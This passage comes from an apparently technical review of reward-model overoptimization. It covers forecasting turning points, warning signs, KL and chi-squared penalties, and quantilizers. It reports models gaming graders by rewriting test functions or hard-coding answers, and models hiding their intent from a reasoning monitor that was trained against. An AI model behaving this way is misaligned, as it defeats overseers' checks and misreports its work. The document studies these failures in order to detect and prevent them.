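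Robust optimization protects only against the variations in U, so designers have to know what might vary and by how much. The framework became safe against small extra loads because its designers had thought to include them in U. If U is too large, designers give up performance for protection they don't need.

### Limits on trust in a model

Engineers can also stop relying on a model's scores beyond some point. Mailhot and colleagues found that chemists in three earlier docking screens had the highest success rate with a cut-off near the top one molecule in 100,000. In their experience, artifacts begin to appear beyond the top one in a million. Keeping the top one in 100,000 is a KL distance of 11.5 nats, more than the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n. The two distances are not directly comparable because their base distributions are so different, but this hand-built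 proxy evidently remains useful under very strong selection.

Lyu and colleagues suggest choosing molecules from across the ranking. In their simulation, they took 20 molecules from each of five bands, from the top 100 down to the top million. For the largest libraries, this reduced the share of artifacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Choosing this way means passing over some of the highest scorers, but they argue that molecules throughout this range may be about equally likely to bind.

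A second scoring method can remove the first method's artifacts if it doesn't share them, as in the AmpC test. Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025) compared eight such methods on ten large screens and found that the most sophisticated ones usually predicted best. Those tend to be slow, so researchers apply them only to molecules that a faster method has already selected.

When engineers optimize with a cheap approximate model and can occasionally run an accurate test, they often use a trust region, which limits how far the design may move in one step. After each step they calculate

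ratio = actual improvement / predicted improvement

If the ratio is near 1, they can allow longer steps. If it is low, they shorten the steps, and if it is negative, they also return to the previous design.

Suppose a search using the earlier straight-line proxy starts at x = 1 and may move by at most 1 per step. The line predicts an improvement of 0.75 at x = 2, and the actual improvement is 0.25, so the search accepts the step. The line predicts another 0.75 at x = 3, but true value falls by 0.25, so the search returns to x = 2 and tries shorter steps. Every step to the right of x = 2 lowers true value, however short it is, so the search stays at the true peak even though the proxy keeps rising. Each step requires an accurate measurement of true value, which might mean testing a wing in a wind tunnel or synthesizing a new molecule for a drug.

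## Can the turning point be predicted before it is passed?

A trust region finds the peak by measuring true value after every step, so it detects a decline only after taking a step too far. Three methods from earlier sections can anticipate the decline, but each requires something that developers often lack. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves require a gold model to score the early part of the search. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to the nearest error requires inputs whose correct label stays the same when random noise is added.

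Other methods use different information, such as the amount of training data or a sample of labelled outputs. Researchers have tested some of these methods much further ahead than others.

### From the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from the number of comparisons available for training the proxy. Their model has a large set of possible responses, whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of them suitable. People supply M comparisons before anyone knows the prompt. An optimizer then uses the comparisons to choose a suitable response, moving at most K nats from the base distribution on average. Whatever method it uses, its expected gain in true value is at most

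σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The first term comes from the limit on optimization pressure. By the earlier formula for shifting a normal distribution, K nats can raise the mean by at most √(2K) standard deviations, even with a perfect proxy.

The second term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contains no information about any other response, so choosing one gives no better than an average result in expectation. At best, the optimizer can pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of m normal draws averages at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean.

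The two terms are equal when K is about log(2pM). If K is smaller, the optimizer doesn't get the full benefit of the data, and if it is larger, the extra pressure can't raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow like log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by 2.3 nats, which takes about ten times as many draws under best-of-n.

More data raises the ceiling slowly. With p = 1, the ceiling is 3.77σ for 600 comparisons and 5.16σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

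To test the prediction, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192. For each proxy they recorded the highest mean gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The curve in √log M also fitted best for the two larger proxies. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy, with an R² of 0.954 compared with 0.951 for √log M.

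The peak clearly rises slowly with the amount of data, but for the smallest proxy the experiment barely distinguishes growth as √log M from growth as log M. The choice between them makes only a moderate difference. If both curves passed through the same values at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing the data to 30 million comparisons would add another 59% of the gain between those two points under √log M and 74% under log M.

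The advice about K has much weaker support than the claim about the peak's height. The theorem limits the gain but does not predict a fall, because the proxy in its proof is a conditional mean, and optimizing it only makes the true value level off. With an ordinary reward model, the true value may start to fall well before the limit. The experiment also doesn't test whether the peak's position follows log(pM). With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 nats, but best-of-n with n = 8,192 reaches only 8.0.

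No one knows p either, which represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. If p is 0.001 instead of 1, the budget shrinks by 6.9 nats, which means one-thousandth as many draws. The rule is probably most useful to a developer who has already found the turning point for one dataset and wants to guess how far it will move with a larger one, because p then cancels out.

### From a labelled sample

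Anyone who has true values for a sample of ordinary outputs can forecast best-of-n directly. Let r(u) be the mean true value of outputs at percentile rank u under the proxy. Best-of-n picks an output of rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the mean true value of its choice is the average of r(u) with those weights. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, treat n as continuous and set the derivative of this average to zero. The turning point then satisfies

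∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is negative for ranks u below e^(−1/n) and positive above it. This boundary is 0.905 for n = 10 and 0.990 for n = 100. An extra draw moves probability from ranks below the boundary to ranks above it, and at the turning point this shift stops increasing the expected value of the intended objective.

In one example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which is highest at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. If r is scaled so that its maximum is 1, the mean true value under best-of-n is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 and 0.03 at n = 1,000. By the equation, the peak is at n = √(12 × 13), or about 12.5.

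Their program, HedgeTune, solves the equation numerically from a list of outputs with both scores. It found the peak in this example and in a test on 60,000 summaries of one online post, where they had made the proxy rank its top scorers in reverse. They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and found the best n for these proxies by trying different values. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell. In others it fell from the first extra draw, so the best choice was n = 1. In the rest it fell or stayed flat and then rose sharply at large n, which they call "reward grokking".

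The main difficulty is getting enough labels. Khalaf and colleagues had gold scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about ten million in all, which is more than any team of human raters could supply. The sample also has to include outputs that the proxy ranks as highly as those the search will select. With n = 1,000, the selected output comes from the top 0.1% of outputs 63% of the time, and a random sample of 3,000 contains only about three of those. A developer can use the same number of labels better by scoring many outputs with the proxy, which needs no human raters, and then asking people to judge some from each band of ranks.

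### More than one turning point

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded true value, the mean true value has at most one peak or valley as n grows. If this is right, a developer who saw a decline could be sure it was permanent. But the proof relies on a result about averages of a fixed function, and the function it is applied to changes with n.

For best-of-n, the conclusion holds under an added condition, that r(u) changes direction at most once. Integrating by parts gives the slope of mean true value as

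∫₀¹ r′(u) uⁿ log(1/u) du

Suppose r rises up to rank c and falls after it. Dividing the slope by cⁿ replaces uⁿ with (u/c)ⁿ without changing the slope's sign. As n grows, this factor shrinks for u < c, where r′ is positive, and grows for u > c, where r′ is negative. So once the slope is negative, it stays negative.

Without the condition the theorem fails. Suppose outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles and outputs above the 99.9th have a true value of 1, and all others have a true value of 0. The chance of picking a good output is

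0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| n | Mean true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |

A developer who stopped at n = 3 would miss the second rise, but continuing too long is more dangerous. If the good and bad outputs are swapped, mean true value is 0.39 at n = 3, 0.95 at n = 50 and 0.37 at n = 1,000, so the recovery is followed by another fall. The earlier example in which one output in 1,000 had an inflated score also produced a rise, a fall and another rise.

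HedgeTune's equation has several solutions in such cases, and a standard root-finder may return the wrong one. Plotting the whole curve avoids this. But no sample can show whether r(u) changes direction again above the highest ranks in that sample.

### From faults that did not appear

A sample that contains no bad outputs still limits how common they can be. Suppose people check N independent outputs from the base distribution and find no faults, where a fault is any output that would do serious harm if the proxy selected it. If the true fault rate is q, a clean sample has probability (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives

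q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

so with 95% confidence the fault rate is at most about 3/N.

In the worst case, every fault outscores every good output, so best-of-n picks a fault whenever it draws one. With a fault rate of q, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most nq. With N = 3,000 clean outputs, the fault rate is at most about 0.1%, and best-of-50 picks a fault at most about 5% of the time. With n = 1,000, the limit rises to 63%, which gives little assurance.

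Keeping the limit at 5% takes about 60 labels per draw, so a developer who wants to use n = 1,000 needs 60,000 labeled outputs with no faults. The method doesn't assume anything about the shape of the errors, how they depend on true value, or how the proxy ranks them. Faults can cluster on a few prompts, provided that the sample contains prompts in the proportions that occur in use and the developer cares about the average over all of them. The method does require that people can recognize faults.

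The guarantee also applies only to best-of-n. Reinforcement learning that concentrated on a fault with a base rate of 0.1% could produce it in about half of all outputs at a KL distance of 2.9 nats, the same distance as best-of-50.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses an extrapolation instead of the worst case. The method estimates how likely each test query is to elicit a given behaviour, then uses the highest probabilities to forecast the risk across many more queries, potentially billions. The forecast assumes that the extremes in the test set show the shape of the tail beyond it, and that future queries resemble past ones. The first assumption can fail if a separate kind of fault is too rare to appear in the test set. For example, the docking artifact that affects one molecule in 100,000 would usually be absent from a sample of 1,000, and fitting the tail more carefully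 would not reveal it. The method also forecasts the effect of more queries, which is not the same as the effect of more optimization.

### From earlier training runs

The most impressive forecast so far is in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which tries to predict when a model trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks will start to exploit a known loophole. The prediction is made before the training run begins. In one of the two loopholes studied, the model could write its own version of the test function, which the grader would then run. In the other, it could hard-code the answers to example tests shown in the prompt. *SimHack* defines the onset of cheating as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled solutions exploit the loophole.

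For each prompt, their simulator stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a cheating one and anything else, without representing the network. At each simulated step, it samples solutions and compares their rewards with those of other solutions to the same prompt. It then shifts the log odds of cheating and of solving correctly, on that prompt and on all the others. It learns the sizes of these shifts from completed runs.

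Deng and colleagues fitted the predictor to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and their rank correlation with the actual medians was 0.85. Five real runs of a recipe predicted five others less well, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, because repeated runs of the same recipe vary so much.

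The initial rate of cheating didn't determine when cheating took over. Some models that rarely cheated before training reached this onset sooner than models that cheated more. The order of the prompts mattered a great deal, and putting easy ones first tended to make the onset earlier. Sampling more solutions per prompt also tended to make it earlier, probably because the model was more likely to find the loophole. Four prompt orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones, and slightly raised the rate of correct solutions before the onset.

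This prediction spans a nearly sevenfold difference in model size and uses no data from the runs it predicts except samples from the untrained model. However, the developer must already know the loophole, have a program that detects it, and use the same pool of prompts in the earlier runs. The onset of cheating also isn't necessarily the turning point, since honest solutions may start to decline long before half of the solutions are cheats.

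### Correlation with spot checks

A developer who can't forecast the peak may still notice it approaching. One natural sign is a falling correlation between proxy score and true value among the optimized model's current outputs.

For one idealized optimizer, mean true value peaks exactly where the correlation between proxy score and true value reaches zero. This optimizer multiplies each output's base probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales the total to 1, where λ is the optimization pressure. The resulting distribution is the best possible result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The peak occurs at zero correlation because the rate at which mean true value changes with λ equals the covariance between proxy score and true value under the current distribution. Khalaf and colleagues prove a similar result for soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability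 proportional to e^(λ × score).

Gans's three-output example shows how much notice this gives:

| λ | Current correlation | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.824 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.857 |
| 30 | −0.06 | 0.862 |
| 50 | −0.80 | 0.850 |
| 100 | −1.00 | 0.784 |

The correlation between the proxy and true value starts falling long before true value does. Measuring this fall requires labels on current outputs, because the correlation in the original sample stays at 0.88. When the correlation is near zero, an estimate from 100 labelled outputs has a standard error of about 0.1, so 100 labels would be enough to detect the drop to 0.35 here. Identifying exactly when true value peaks would take many more.

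This sign can fail, as it did in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment. They tracked the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window. It stayed near zero throughout training, so there was no drop to warn them that accuracy was falling, though it was already doing so within the first 45 steps.

The correlation probably gave no warning because of how they scored true reward in the spot checks: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. A model that is right about half the time averages close to 0 on this scale, so its score barely falls when it stops answering. Their figures imply that the average fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03 while accuracy collapsed.

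They also designed a score to detect text that merely looks like legal reasoning. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, and by the end no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. This was one run of one model, but any warning sign that shares features with the proxy will move with it.

### Disagreement and internal signals

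Disagreement among several reward models is another sign, and measuring it requires no new labels. But reward models trained on the same data can make the same error and so show no disagreement, as image classifiers do when they rely on the same fragile patterns. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a negative result for using disagreement to choose which outputs people should label. That test used only three random seeds, but Gleave and Irving had found in 2022 that choosing by ensemble uncertainty was no better than choosing at random. If disagreement doesn't identify the outputs most worth labelling, it is unlikely to warn reliably of the turning point.

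Other researchers examine the policy's internal activations. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compares them for eight overoptimized responses and eight normal ones and finds clear differences. The sample is tiny, and the researchers already knew which responses were bad, whereas a useful warning would have to appear before the responses deteriorate.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closer to this by measuring whether a model predicts what the grader will accept, as distinct from whether its solution does the intended task. In the programming environment it studies, visible cheating appears only in models that also show this signal. But the signal was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions, and the paper suggests that safety training can partly keep it from leading to cheating. A warning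 based on this signal alone could therefore flag models that seldom cheat.

The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues lists several other internal signs, including unusual positions in the reward model's internal representation and a drop in the size of the policy's final-layer activations. It also explains that KL distance, the most common measure, is a poor warning sign because it measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction. A policy can adopt a flattering tone with very little increase in KL.

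### Tests with known onsets

Researchers can test a warning sign properly only if they know when the failure began. To make that possible, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built the flaw themselves in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One language model graded answers against a rubric, and a second added a bonus whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a particular layout, a blessing or self-praise. The researchers dated the onset to the point where the gap between the total reward and the grade alone had grown and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

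Cheating emerged in six of eight runs, beginning as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. The researchers then gave several detectors the prompts, answers and total scores from these six runs, but not the separate grades.

The best detector, an agent built for the task, misjudged the onset of cheating by an average of 20 steps. Two monitors that judged the model's written reasoning one step at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and giving one of them the proxy scores didn't help. General coding agents found cheating in every run but sometimes placed its onset far too early, at step 121 instead of 301 in one run and step 158 instead of 460 in another. In a third run, two of them placed it about 100 steps too late. All six runs involved cheating, so the comparison doesn't show how often the detectors would raise an alarm in a run without it.

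Even the best detector doesn't predict anything. It works by comparing early and late answers, so it dates the onset after it has happened.

One measurement did give advance notice. In the first 60 steps, before any run had begun to cheat, the researchers calculated the odds that a successful answer had the rewarded feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer:

| Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (step) |
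|---|---|
| 1.09 | 116 |
| 1.02 | 68 |
| 0.91 | 91 |
| 0.86 | 301 |
| 0.57 | 460 |
| 0.53 | 478 |

A feature that tends to accompany good answers becomes more common as they do, so the model finds the bonus sooner. The rank correlation is −0.83, but with six runs this is only suggestive. The table leaves out the two runs without cheating, and the calculation requires a developer to know in advance which feature the model will exploit.

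### When the warning becomes a target

A warning sign can stop working once developers act on it. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early based on such signs or add them to the reward, which puts the signs under optimization pressure. They describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and caught it cheating. When the researchers included the monitor in the reward, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

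Stopping a run when an alarm sounds puts much less pressure on the model to evade the alarm than training against it does, because stopping gives the model no gradient. But a team that discards every run with an alarm and keeps the rest is still selecting for runs that the alarm misses.

A long period without divergence doesn't rule out a later turning point either. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes small language models that cheat on programming tasks, switch to solving them honestly for a while, and then go back to cheating. The researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, at levels from 50 down to 10, and lower limits shortened the honest period. On easier tasks, one model never went back to cheating, but a weaker one did. During the honest period, the scarcity of correct solutions would have been a developer's only reason to expect the cheating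 to return.

### Abrupt changes

All these forecasts extend some trend, so a sudden change could make them wrong. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on flawed rewards in several simulated environments. In some cases larger agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and the true reward sometimes dropped suddenly between one size and the next. The agents' behaviour usually changed qualitatively at the same point as these drops, which the paper calls phase transitions.

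During training, a change can look sudden even if the process behind it is smooth. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of using a certain trick before training, and each training step raises the log odds of the trick by the same amount. Halfway to the step where the trick appears in half of all outputs, it still appears in only about one in 32,000. Three quarters of the way there, it appears in about one in 180. Someone who inspected 1,000 outputs at the halfway point would almost certainly not see the trick.

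The log odds of the trick would have risen steadily all along. A developer who knows the trick can measure the probability the model assigns to an example of it, instead of waiting for one to turn up. Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks log odds, which may be part of why it works. Developers can't do this for a trick that nobody has thought of, because they have no example to measure.

Changes between models are harder to predict. If a small model can't carry out a trick at all, its training runs show no trend to extrapolate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that tests of intermediate versions give limited assurance about the final one, because some abilities appear after a small increase in size or training. But it adds that the internal mechanism may develop gradually even when the behaviour appears suddenly, which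 is a good reason to keep working on internal signals.

Recent studies mostly find that cheating becomes less common as models improve. In *SpecBench* (2026), nearly all coding agents did well on the tests they could see, but stronger agents' scores dropped less on hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports lower cheating rates among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models but no significant trend over time, and its results don't rule out that cheating is moving to harder tasks. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models cheated less across a range of 2 to 32 billion parameters, though the largest still had a cheating rate of 11.9% under the best conditions.

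These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Pan and colleagues. When an honest solution earns full reward, as in most programming tasks, a more capable model has less to gain from cheating. When another outcome scores higher on the proxy than the best one, as with Pan and colleagues' misweighted rewards, a more capable agent gets closer to the wrong optimum. The direction of the trend therefore probably depends on whether the proxy gives its highest score to honest work. A developer can sometimes check this before training by comparing the scores of an excellent honest answer and the best cheat anyone can devise.

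## Does staying close to typical behaviour prevent the failure?

A developer can limit how far optimization moves a model away from its usual outputs, instead of trying to foresee every way the model could exploit the proxy. If the proxy is accurate on typical outputs, a model that keeps producing them should be safe. Whether this works depends on how the developer measures closeness.

### The KL penalty

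In reinforcement learning against a reward model, developers usually subtract a penalty for KL distance from the base distribution:

maximize E[U] − τ × KL

Here E[U] is the average proxy score and τ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this penalty is the idealized optimizer from the discussion of spot checks, with λ = 1/τ. In Gans's three-output example, weakening the penalty therefore makes true value rise and then fall. The penalty determines where the model stops on this curve of true value, but it doesn't change the curve. Gao and colleagues likewise found that the penalty acted like early stopping.

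A KL limit also restricts rare events only weakly. Suppose some kind of output has base probability p, and optimization raises this to P. The KL distance is then at least

P log(P/p) + (1 − P) log( (1 − P)/(1 − p) )

The output's rarity enters only through a logarithm. With a limit of 1 nat, an output that the base model produces once in a million draws can rise to 9.5% of all outputs, and one that it produces once in a billion draws can still rise to 5.9%.

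### Unlimited proxy score at almost no distance

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score while their KL distance is arbitrarily close to zero. One such policy raises the total probability of all outputs that score above a high threshold t to c/t, and slightly scales down the probability of the rest to compensate. The boosted outputs each score more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average.

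If p is the base probability of scoring above t, this costs roughly (c/t) × log(1/p) nats. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The table shows the cost of raising the average score by at least about 10, for a power-law tail with p = 1/t³ and an exponential tail with p = e^(−t):

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, power-law tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
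|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

If true value is light-tailed, its average can't change much at such a small KL distance, so the policy's proxy score is enormous but its outputs are no better than before. This result holds even if error and true value are not independent. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises mean true value without limit when error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit.

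The theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that KL distance and proxy score are more likely to grow together under a fixed penalty. They are more worried about developers who hold KL distance at a fixed value, because a decline in the quality of the model's other outputs then allows more extreme tricks.

The paper's measurements give some reassurance. The best sequence found by editing tokens scored about 1.9 points above the average for Llama's own text, but Llama had almost no chance of writing it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.019 in average score. (The paper prints 0.02571, but its figures multiply to 0.019.) At the same distance, a developer could instead keep only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary answers.

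But this is how far a model must move from typical behaviour to produce one exact text. A trick that works in many different texts, such as flattery, requires a much smaller move, because the distance depends on their total base probability.

A bounded proxy score rules out the construction. Replacing each raw score with its percentile rank, from 0 to 1, is one way to bound it. The best policy under the KL penalty then makes no output more than about λ times as likely as before, once λ is above 3 or so. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-n can imitate this policy almost exactly if n is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. At the same average rank, its KL distance is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible.

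Bounding also has a drawback when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its developer clips the reward, all losses beyond the limit receive the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

### Quantilizers

A stricter approach limits how much more likely any single output can become. Jessica Taylor proposed such a rule, the quantilizer, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

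The guarantee takes one line to derive. Let c(y) be the harm that output y does, which can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer's probability Q(y) is never more than the base probability π₀(y) divided by q, so

Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q) c(y) = (1/q) × Σ π₀(y) c(y)

Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q. If the base distribution causes harm once in 10,000 draws, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes it at most once in 100. This worst case occurs when every harmful output is in the top 1%. The bound holds whatever the harm is and however the proxy's errors are distributed.

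Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since it makes no output more than n times as likely. But when the limit is 100 times, the quantilizer's average percentile rank is 99.5, compared with 99.0 for best-of-100. *When to use quantilization* explains that Taylor proved quantilizing gains the most proxy score for any given limit on how many times more likely an output can become.

A rule that accepts any output above a certain score gives no such protection, because the highest-scoring output also satisfies it.

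#### When the guarantee fails

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses the guarantee to derive a lower bound on true value. If the proxy never underrates an output and overrates outputs by k on average over the base distribution, the quantilizer's mean true value is at least its mean proxy score minus k/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee.

This guarantee can fail if the proxy can also underrate outputs. For example, a proxy might overrate 1% of outputs by 100 points and underrate the rest by about 1. Its average error is zero, but every output in the top 1% could be overrated by 100. Carey shows that when errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. The average size of the errors, ignoring their sign, would still give a limit, but estimating it requires a sample that contains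 the rare large errors.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Each quantilizer was implemented as a neural network trained to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three tasks, the quantilizers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy. On the hopping task, copying the top 1% of demonstrations also worked much better than copying all of them, but larger fractions hardly helped. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than networks that copied everything. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, but a network that imitates a few selected games only approximates a quantilizer.

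Repeated decisions are a more serious problem, because an agent that quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 10% can make a particular sequence up to 10 billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires a base distribution over them. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

### χ² penalties

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is a compromise between KL distance and a strict limit on the ratio:

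χ² = Σ π(y) × ( π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 )

KL distance averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), while χ² averages the ratio itself. An output that has become a million times as likely counts as 13.8 in the KL average and as a million in the χ² average.

The next table shows how common an output can become under each kind of limit. Each limit is just loose enough to allow sampling from the top 37% of outputs.

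| Base probability | KL at most 1 nat | χ² at most 1.72 | Ratio at most 2.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 1.3% | 0.027% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 0.13% | 0.00027% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 5.9% | 0.004% | 0.00000027% |

In Gans's example, replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty raises the peak in mean true value from 0.862 to 0.878, because the model can stop producing the mediocre output B before the bad output C becomes common. But if the penalty is weak enough, the model still ends up producing only C.

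#### A guarantee based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* uses χ² to turn an ordinary correlation into a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy score and true value over the base distribution, and measure changes in each in standard deviations. Then

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × ( gain in proxy score − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

This is because the proxy score equals r times true value plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with true value and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation under the base policy times √χ², so the remainder can contribute at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² to the gain in proxy score.

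The bound holds however the errors depend on true value, but it soon stops being useful as selection gets stricter. Suppose the proxy score is normally distributed and r = 0.9. Sampling from the top 10% raises the score by 1.76 standard deviations and guarantees a gain of 0.50 standard deviations in true value. If selection is stricter than about the top 4%, the bound no longer guarantees any gain. With r = 0.99, it still guarantees a gain for the top 1% but not for the top 0.1%.

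The formula also requires the correct correlation r. In the earlier example, where one output in 1,000 scored 10 points too high, a sample of 500 outputs would usually contain no inflated score. The estimated r would then be exactly 1, and the recommended penalty, which is proportional to √(1 − r²), would be zero.

#### Actions or their consequences

For an agent that acts over many steps, *Correlated Proxies* recommends limiting changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there. Penalties usually limit only changes in the choice of action in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, slightly smaller doses at each step eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The policy chose actions much as the base policy did, but its patients ended up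 in very different states.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs for each method at its best penalty strength. Higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
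| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Every kind of penalty prevented most of the damage, but choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a developer with only a proxy wouldn't have. For glucose control, penalizing occupancy instead of actions mattered far more than replacing KL with χ². For watering tomatoes, χ² did much better than KL when the penalty applied to occupancy, but no better when it applied to actions. In the pandemic task, penalties on actions gave essentially no improvement over the base policy. The occupancy columns are blank for the chatbot because penalizing occupancy is equivalent to penalizing actions when a model gives a single answer.

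#### Language models

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, made a similar change to DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. DPO scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Their version, χPO, adds the ratio itself to the logarithm. If true rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty has weight τ, the best policy under the new penalty makes no answer more than about 1 + R/τ times as likely as the reference model does, while a KL penalty allows a factor of about e^(R/τ). With R = 1 and τ = 0.05, these limits are 21 and 485 million.

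They give an example in which half of the base model's answers have a value of 0.5. Two other answers are very rare, one excellent and one worthless. If neither appears in the training comparisons, the learned reward may rank the worthless one higher. With 1,000 comparisons and τ = 0.032, the policy with the KL penalty then gives the worthless answer almost every time. With the same mistaken reward, the policy with their penalty gives it at most about 3% of the time.

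Their guarantee compares the trained model with any better policy that someone might have wanted. The amount of data needed depends on how well the base model covers that policy. For DPO, the amount depends instead on how well the base model covers the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

They tested both methods on summarization with a model of 1 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the judge:

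| Penalty strength | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The results suggest that χPO tolerates a poor choice of settings much better than the other method, which matters when nobody knows where the turning point is. The best results for the two methods differ by less than the standard error, so they don't show that χPO reaches a higher peak. The same τ also keeps χPO much closer to the base model, so some of its advantage comes from a stronger limit rather than a better kind. Its win rate still fell to 48.0% after four passes at the standard setting.

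Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply a χ² penalty when selecting answers, without retraining the model. Their method draws N answers, uses their scores to set a threshold, and accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds that threshold. Drawing more answers only brings the result closer to the intended distribution, so N no longer controls the optimization pressure. They prove that mean true value stays above a fixed floor however large N gets, although it can still decline towards that floor.

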